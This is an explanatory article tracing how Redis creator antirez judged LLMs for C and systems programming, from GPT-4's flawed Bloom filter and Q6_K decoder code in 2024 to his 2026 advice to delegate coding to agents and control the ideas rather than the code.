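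The version from deepseek-coder comes closest to what Sanfilippo wanted. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Whether it raises or lowers the total depends on the bits already there, so the shift depends on the string, not only its length. The function still adds i to each letter's code, but the last XOR keeps "hal" and "ibm" from mapping to the same bits. This does not guarantee a rate of 5%, and Sanfilippo reported no measurements for any of the functions.

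He was impressed that a model running on his laptop had found the cause of the problem and proposed a valid alternative, and he called this some form of reasoning. He acknowledged that his prompt had helped. The prompt contained most of the diagnosis, since he told deepseek-coder that the hashes were badly distributed when he changed the identifier and asked whether his way of mixing it in was poor. The model agreed, but its explanation was muddled. It warned that the identifier might be too large or unevenly distributed, when the problem was that every string moved by the same amount. Sanfilippo also wrote that no book, documentation or Google search could have supplied such an answer. The York page mentions a variant of djb2 that uses XOR instead of addition, though not how to add an identifier.

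The three answers are weak evidence for the rule that "larger is better", which Sanfilippo drew from Mixtral's failure. Mixtral has more total weights than deepseek-coder, yet deepseek-coder wrote a better function than Mixtral did, and arguably a better one than GPT-4 did. However, Mixtral uses fewer weights at a time, so which of the two local models is larger depends on whether one counts all the weights or only those in use. The prompts also differed.

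### The Q6_K format

The second task came from Sanfilippo's project at the time, a library that reads and writes GGUF files, the format in which llama.cpp loads quantized models. One of the encodings in these files is Q6_K, which stores each weight as a 6-bit number from 0 to 63. It handles weights in blocks of 256, and each block takes up 210 bytes:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 128 | The lower 4 bits of each weight, two weights to a byte |
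| 64 | The upper 2 bits of each weight, four weights to a byte |
| 16 | One signed scale for each group of 16 weights |
| 2 | One scale for the whole block, a 16-bit floating-point number |

The 1,680 bits come to 6.5625 bits per weight. According to the documentation of *oxillama-quant 0.1.1*, another library for these formats, the recovered weight is the product of the block's scale, the group's scale, and the 6-bit number minus 32. Subtracting 32 changes the range from 0 to 63 into −32 to 31, so that weights can be negative.

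The hard part is finding each weight's six bits, because llama.cpp stores neighbouring weights in different bytes for speed. It splits the block into two halves of 128 weights, each with 64 bytes of lower bits, 32 bytes of upper bits and 8 scales. For weight j of a half, counting from 0, Sanfilippo's own function takes the lower bits from byte j mod 64 (the remainder after dividing j by 64), using the lower half of the byte if j is below 64 and the upper half otherwise. It takes the upper bits from byte j mod 32, where the first 32 weights use the lowest pair of bits, the next 32 use the next pair, and so on. The scale is number j/16, rounded down.

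As an example with invented byte values, weight 100 of the first half has its lower bits in the upper half of byte 36, since 100 mod 64 is 36. If that byte is 1011 0111, the lower bits are 1011, or 11. The upper bits are in the highest pair of byte 4 in the second part of the block, since 100 mod 32 is 4. If that byte is 10 01 11 00, the upper bits are 10, or 2. The 6-bit number is 2 × 16 + 11 = 43, and subtracting 32 leaves 11. The weight uses scale number 6. If that scale is −20 and the block's scale is 1/1024, the weight is 11 × (−20)/1024, or about −0.215.

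Sanfilippo gave GPT-4 the definition of the block and llama.cpp's decoding function, which together contain all of this and were easily short enough for the model to read at once. He asked it to outline the format, but GPT-4 struggled to explain which weights were in the lower half of a byte and which were in the upper half. He then asked for a simpler function that did the same job, in case it could show in code what it couldn't explain in words. The result was "broken in many ways". The indexes were wrong, so the function took bits from the wrong places. It also mishandled the sign by converting the result to an unsigned byte, which cannot hold a negative number, so −21, for example, becomes 235.

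He had already run into this problem while writing the library. He had tried ChatGPT first, then worked the format out himself from llama.cpp's code, which was much faster. He used pen and paper to trace each bit the decoder extracts to where it was stored. He then wrote his own decoder, with long comments documenting the format. He considered these comments his real contribution, and they were what he had wanted the model to write.

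Similar mistakes occur outside GPT-4's code. The *GGUF Q6_K Dequantization Fix Report* (2026) describes a bug in another project, whose decoder put the weights in the wrong order and matched them with the wrong scales. The program still ran, but the language model it loaded produced a different next token than it did with llama.cpp's decoder. The format is easy to misread, but anyone with a correct decoder can easily catch the error by comparing the results.

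### Sanfilippo's explanation

Sanfilippo blamed the poor Bloom filter on weak reasoning combined with sources that might be scarce or poor. Scarcity is the least likely of these causes, since he called Bloom filters widespread. Poor sources are more plausible, because sample code often stops at two hash functions to keep things short. But recognizing that a program should use the number 4 after computing it doesn't require a source on Bloom filters.

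The Q6_K task better distinguishes between possible causes of failure, because the prompt contained everything GPT-4 needed and missing facts therefore cannot explain the result. GPT-4 failed to keep track of several indexes through nested loops. Unfamiliarity with the format may still have contributed, since llama.cpp was less than a year old and GPT-4 had probably read little or nothing about the format in training. People also find code easier to follow when they have seen similar code before.

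Sanfilippo also reported that in a separate session, GPT-4 successfully decompiled the hash function it had written, working back from the compiled machine instructions to readable code, and understood precisely what the function was for. He concluded that it would be wrong to call LLMs useless for system programming. Reading machine instructions does take care, but djb2 is an easy case. Its starting value of 5381 and multiplication by 33 are so distinctive that a model with a vast memory could identify it with little reasoning.

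Sanfilippo also wrote that LLMs did very badly at algorithms and system programming even when the task seemed to require no more reasoning than they managed in Python. If so, something other than reasoning must account for the difference. The sources could explain it, and so could the way Sanfilippo judged the code. He read the C as an expert looking for faults, but accepted the Airbnb script because it worked on the first try.

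Sanfilippo also wrote that GPT-4 could write a suitable hash function when he asked for one, but did not include it when writing the complete filter. GPT-4 did better with the narrower request, but its corrected function still did not produce decorrelated hashes, so the contrast is less clear than he suggested.

A handful of prompts is too few to show which of these explanations is right. LLM output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce a good program on one try and a bad one on the next. A single failure is weak evidence even against a success rate of 19 in 20. Sanfilippo said that the failures matched his experience over several months, which is stronger evidence than the prompts, but he also said that he had tried LLMs on such work only a few times. He included the code from llama.cpp so that readers could repeat the second experiment.

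Sanfilippo bet that it was "just a matter of months" before GPT could document a format like Q6_K, because the task required no breakthrough, only "a bit of scaling". This suggests that he attributed the weak reasoning he complained of at least partly to model size. (By January 2026 he was writing a complete image-generating program in C with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as Willison (2026) noted.) He set no deadline for the bet and did not say what would count as success, but half of the task can be tested exactly, by checking whether a model's decoder produces the same 256 weights as llama.cpp's. The written explanation, which he wanted most, is harder to grade.

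## How readers responded and how Sanfilippo changed his advice

The user nalgeon submitted the essay to Hacker News, where it had 443 points and 285 comments in a snapshot from early January 2024. These figures measure interest, not agreement. On Sanfilippo's blog, antirez, the essay had 146,453 views after 21 days and 297,391 after 757 days, in late January 2026, so about half of the views came in the first three weeks.

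Both passages that Willison quoted on 2 January are about the models' strengths. In one, Sanfilippo says he uses LLMs partly to avoid wasting mental energy on uninteresting work. In the other, he writes that they can help someone who knows nothing about a topic learn something about it. Neither passage mentions that GPT-4 had failed to help him with C programming.

Another summary made the essay sound more certain than it was. In *Redis Founder antirez Reflects on Large Language Models in 2024*, the Cognitive Technology Team reported that Sanfilippo believed generative AI "only makes already strong programmers even stronger", but he had written that he feared this would be so, at least initially.

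Over the next two and a half years, Sanfilippo reversed much of the essay's practical advice. In 2024 he asked a chat model questions and wrote the difficult code himself. By July 2026 he was telling most programmers to let models write the code and to spend little time reading it.

### From copying by hand to coding agents

Sanfilippo's advice changed quickly in mid-2025, more than a year after the essay. In May he still described AI on his blog, antirez, as useful but "so incredibly behind human intelligence". In July he wrote there that progress since the essay had completely changed the situation. He now worked with two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, because comparing their ideas helped him understand hard design problems. He also had them review his code for vector sets, the Redis data type for similarity search, and they found many bugs before any user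 did.

His view of the models' C had also changed. He complained that they filled Python programs with unnecessary dependencies and said that their C tended to be "much better". He was discussing coding style, however, and C code with few dependencies can still contain the kind of error GPT-4 made in the Bloom filter.

He advised programmers to give a model research papers, as much of the existing code as possible, and everything they knew about the problem, including tempting solutions that would not work well. Vector sets were too new to be in the models' training data, so he pasted in the README, the file that explains them, and found that the models could then use vector sets "at expert level immediately". In 2024, GPT-4 had been unable to explain the Q6_K format even when given the whole decoder. The later models were evidently better at using information they had not learned in training,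 although they were given an explanation in plain words rather than a decoder.

Sanfilippo still let models write whole programs only when the programs were small and disposable. On harder projects, he wrote, models working alone produced fragile code that was needlessly large and complex. He therefore told programmers to avoid coding agents and to copy code by hand between their terminal and the model's web page, which forced them to follow every step. He promised to be the first to switch when agents could do superb work.

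Sanfilippo changed his advice within six months. By 11 January 2026, he was writing on his blog, antirez, that for most projects it no longer made sense for programmers to write the code themselves, except for fun. He called system programming "particularly apt" for LLMs because they did best on isolated work that could be represented as text. In the 2024 essay, he had written that LLMs almost never gave an experienced system programmer an acceptable solution.

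He supported this with four tasks that had taken him hours instead of weeks. In one, Claude Code took five minutes to write a 700-line C library for running embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The library ran 15% slower than PyTorch but gave the same output, so PyTorch could be used to check directly that it was correct. But networks of this type were already common, so the task also suited a model that mostly combines familiar patterns.

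For another task, he gave Claude Code the design document for changes he had recently made to Redis Streams, a data type for sequences of events. It reproduced his work in about 20 minutes, and he thought it took that long mostly because he was slow to check and approve its commands. Sanfilippo had already done the design, so the task tested whether an agent could carry out an expert's plan.

The third task was to fix Redis tests that failed only occasionally, because of timing problems or because programs were stuck waiting for each other. Claude Code ran the tests until the failures recurred, inspected the running processes and fixed the bugs. GPT-4 could not have done this through the ChatGPT website, however well it reasoned, because it had access only to what Sanfilippo pasted in. Some of the progress since 2024 therefore came from giving models tools.

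In the last task, he improved his linenoise library. He added support for UTF-8, the standard encoding for text in almost all writing systems, and a testing framework that uses a simulated terminal to show what appears at each screen position. He had always wanted such a framework but could not justify the effort for a side project. Similarly, he would never have attempted the Bluetooth client without ChatGPT.

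Sanfilippo's essay described two failures alongside his successes, but his January 2026 post describes only successes, so readers can't tell from it how often agents failed him.

### Redis arrays and DwarfStar

The gain was less dramatic on a larger project. From January to early May 2026, Sanfilippo developed a new array type for Redis. He wrote on antirez that he could probably have built an array type in the same four months before LLMs existed, but with AI he produced a much more ambitious one.

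Sanfilippo wanted users to be able to store a value at position 293,842,948,324 without making Redis reserve memory for all the earlier positions, which would take about 2.35 terabytes at 8 bytes each. His design divided the array into slices of 4,096 positions, so that Redis could create only the slices it needed. Redis still needed a directory to find the slices, and a single directory reaching that far would have about 71.7 million entries and take up 574 megabytes, even to locate one value. Partway through the work, he added another level, a directory of directories, so that Redis could leave out most of the directory as well. He wrote that he made no compromises on this because he had AI.

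He spent the first month on the specification, which he began by hand and then developed with Claude Opus and GPT 5.3. In the second month, the models wrote the code while he reviewed it. Once the code worked and had passed extensive tests, he read it line by line. He still found many small inefficiencies and design errors, and rewrote many modules, partly by hand. He concluded that for high-quality system programming "you have to still be fully involved".

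DwarfStar, his program for running local models, took far less time. In a May 2026 post in *News posted by antirez*, he wrote that nobody could have built it in one week without GPT 5.5. DwarfStar quantizes some weights to 2 bits and others to 8, so that a very large model fits on a computer with 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory.

One likely reason for the difference is that DwarfStar had a clearer target. A program that runs an existing model must reproduce that model's calculations, so Sanfilippo could compare its results with those of other programs, though he reported that the others sometimes contained more errors. No existing program defined how a Redis array should behave. Even for DwarfStar, he wrote on antirez, he had to understand the subject, choose a design and know what performance to aim for, rather than just ask for a program and expect it to work.

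Sanfilippo called this way of working "automatic programming" and objected when people called it vibe coding. He explained on his blog, antirez, that a vibe coder describes a program in very general terms and accepts whatever design the model produces.

### Whether to read the code

In his July 2026 antirez post "Control the ideas, not the code", Sanfilippo argued that programmers who controlled the ideas in their software often gained nothing by reading its code. He said that no one could properly review 5,000 new lines a day, and that LLMs were very good at the details of code but weaker at large ideas. A programmer could ask the model how a part worked and judge whether the design was right, which was much faster than reading every function. They could then spend the time saved on testing and deciding what the software should do.

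The programmer Matteo Collina asked Sanfilippo if he hadn't said that he checked all AI-generated code for Redis. Sanfilippo replied that he did, and was doing so again for a change that would halve the memory used by sorted sets, a Redis data type. But he now considered these reviews mostly pointless and did them out of respect for users, many of whom would open the files and modify them by hand. He expected reviews by Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to find far more errors than his own. Given the choice, he would use the time to test the code and have LLMs write a document explaining each data structure in ordinary language.

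His own experience with arrays is evidence against this. Ten weeks earlier, he had described finding design errors by reading code that already worked. He thought newer models had since made such reading less useful, but he published no comparison of the errors he found with those the models found.

In a later July post on antirez, Sanfilippo cited Linus Torvalds as a programmer who stopped trying to write everything himself and became the leader who "owns the ideas". The comparison supports delegation better than leaving code unread, because Torvalds can leave much of the reading to maintainers he trusts, who review changes before he accepts them into Linux.

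In *control the ideas not the code*, a discussion on the forum Tildes, a programmer objected that nobody can know whether a model has followed an idea without looking at the code. The programmer had asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a short script to update a network route. Linux would run the script whenever a connection changed and supply the address of the gateway, the machine through which traffic leaves the local network. If the address was missing, Claude's script tried to work it out. But a missing address meant that the connection had no default route yet, and the script only had to exit because Linux would run it again once there was one.

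The example is a good one because Claude's version would have worked, and tests that check whether a program works usually miss unnecessary code. The programmer wrote that models keep adding redundant checks like this one and then fail to keep them consistent. Asking Claude to explain the design might have exposed the mistake, but only if the programmer had asked about that part and knew how Linux handles routes.

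Sanfilippo had partly conceded the point in June, in *A new era for software testing* on antirez. He wrote that AI-written code did not match the best hand-written software in structure or "economy of complexity", but he thought it usually surpassed decent hand-written code if the programmer managed the process well. His remedy was more testing. For the Redis arrays, he had an agent build a large application, set up realistic servers and simulate days of use by many people while looking for anything odd. Agents could also look for features that users would find surprising or poorly explained. He expected this testing to make up for only part of the loss in quality.

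Another participant on Tildes, DrStone, had settled on a compromise: using Claude Code for most work, but planning each change in detail and having Claude criticise both the plan and the result in fresh sessions. At first DrStone checked every line. After some months, DrStone spent only a few minutes skimming complex or critical changes and sometimes accepted small fixes without reading them. DrStone had begun with no trust in Claude's output and had seen what it produced in one large, mature codebase. A programmer starting a new project with an unfamiliar model would have less reason to skip reading the code.

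Beginners were the one group Sanfilippo remained unsure about. A programmer needs a mental picture of how a program works to judge its design, and he doubted that beginners had enough experience to form one. He wrote that nobody yet knew how well they would need to understand the code itself. He still wanted them to learn to write programs, such as a small database or an interpreter (a program that runs other programs), but did not think that reviewing a model's code for a customer's website would teach them much. His essay had raised a similar worry, that LLMs would mainly help people who already had an advantage.

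### METR's measurements

Sanfilippo's posts describe the experience of one unusually skilled programmer. METR uses a more systematic measure called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026 METR added more open-ended and far longer tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also concluded that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

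Sanfilippo advised against agents in July 2025 and recommended them in January 2026. At the original rate, the time horizon would have nearly tripled between those dates, so his change of mind fits a period of fast improvement. But a model still fails half of the tasks that are as long as its time horizon, and a correct answer may lack the economy he valued in good code.

METR also tested models' judgement by asking them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to use on such tasks because no program can quickly check the result. These findings give some support to Sanfilippo's advice that people should keep control of the ideas, although designing an evaluation is a different skill from designing a database.

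### The two forecasts

Sanfilippo did not revisit in these posts his prediction that GPT would be able to document a format like Q6_K in "just a matter of months", but he did describe related abilities. By July 2025, a year and a half after the essay, he trusted models to find bugs in difficult C code. In May 2026, he credited GPT 5.5 with making DwarfStar possible. DwarfStar loads quantized models from GGUF files, the kind of file he was working on when GPT-4 failed. By then, models could evidently help write working code for such encodings, but he did not report whether they could also explain one clearly from its decoder, as he had wanted.

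A model may have been able to do this long before July 2025. The posts also don't show whether "a bit of scaling" would have been enough, because the models he praised had benefited from reinforcement learning, and from 2026 he was using them as agents with tools.

He also forecast that routine programming might not be "the best place to be in five or ten years" (2029 to 2034). In January 2026 he admitted on antirez that he had expected AI to take at least a few more years to completely reshape programming, and to affect a narrower range of work. His warning in the essay applied to programmers who repeatedly write slightly different versions of the same thing. Two years later, he was saying that AI could write most code, including code for system programming, his own area of expertise.

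Sanfilippo wrote that he did not know whether companies whose programmers became more productive would build more software or employ fewer people. He worried about people losing their jobs and urged readers to vote for governments that would support them. He advised programmers to spend weeks testing the new tools and, if they were disappointed, to try again every few months.
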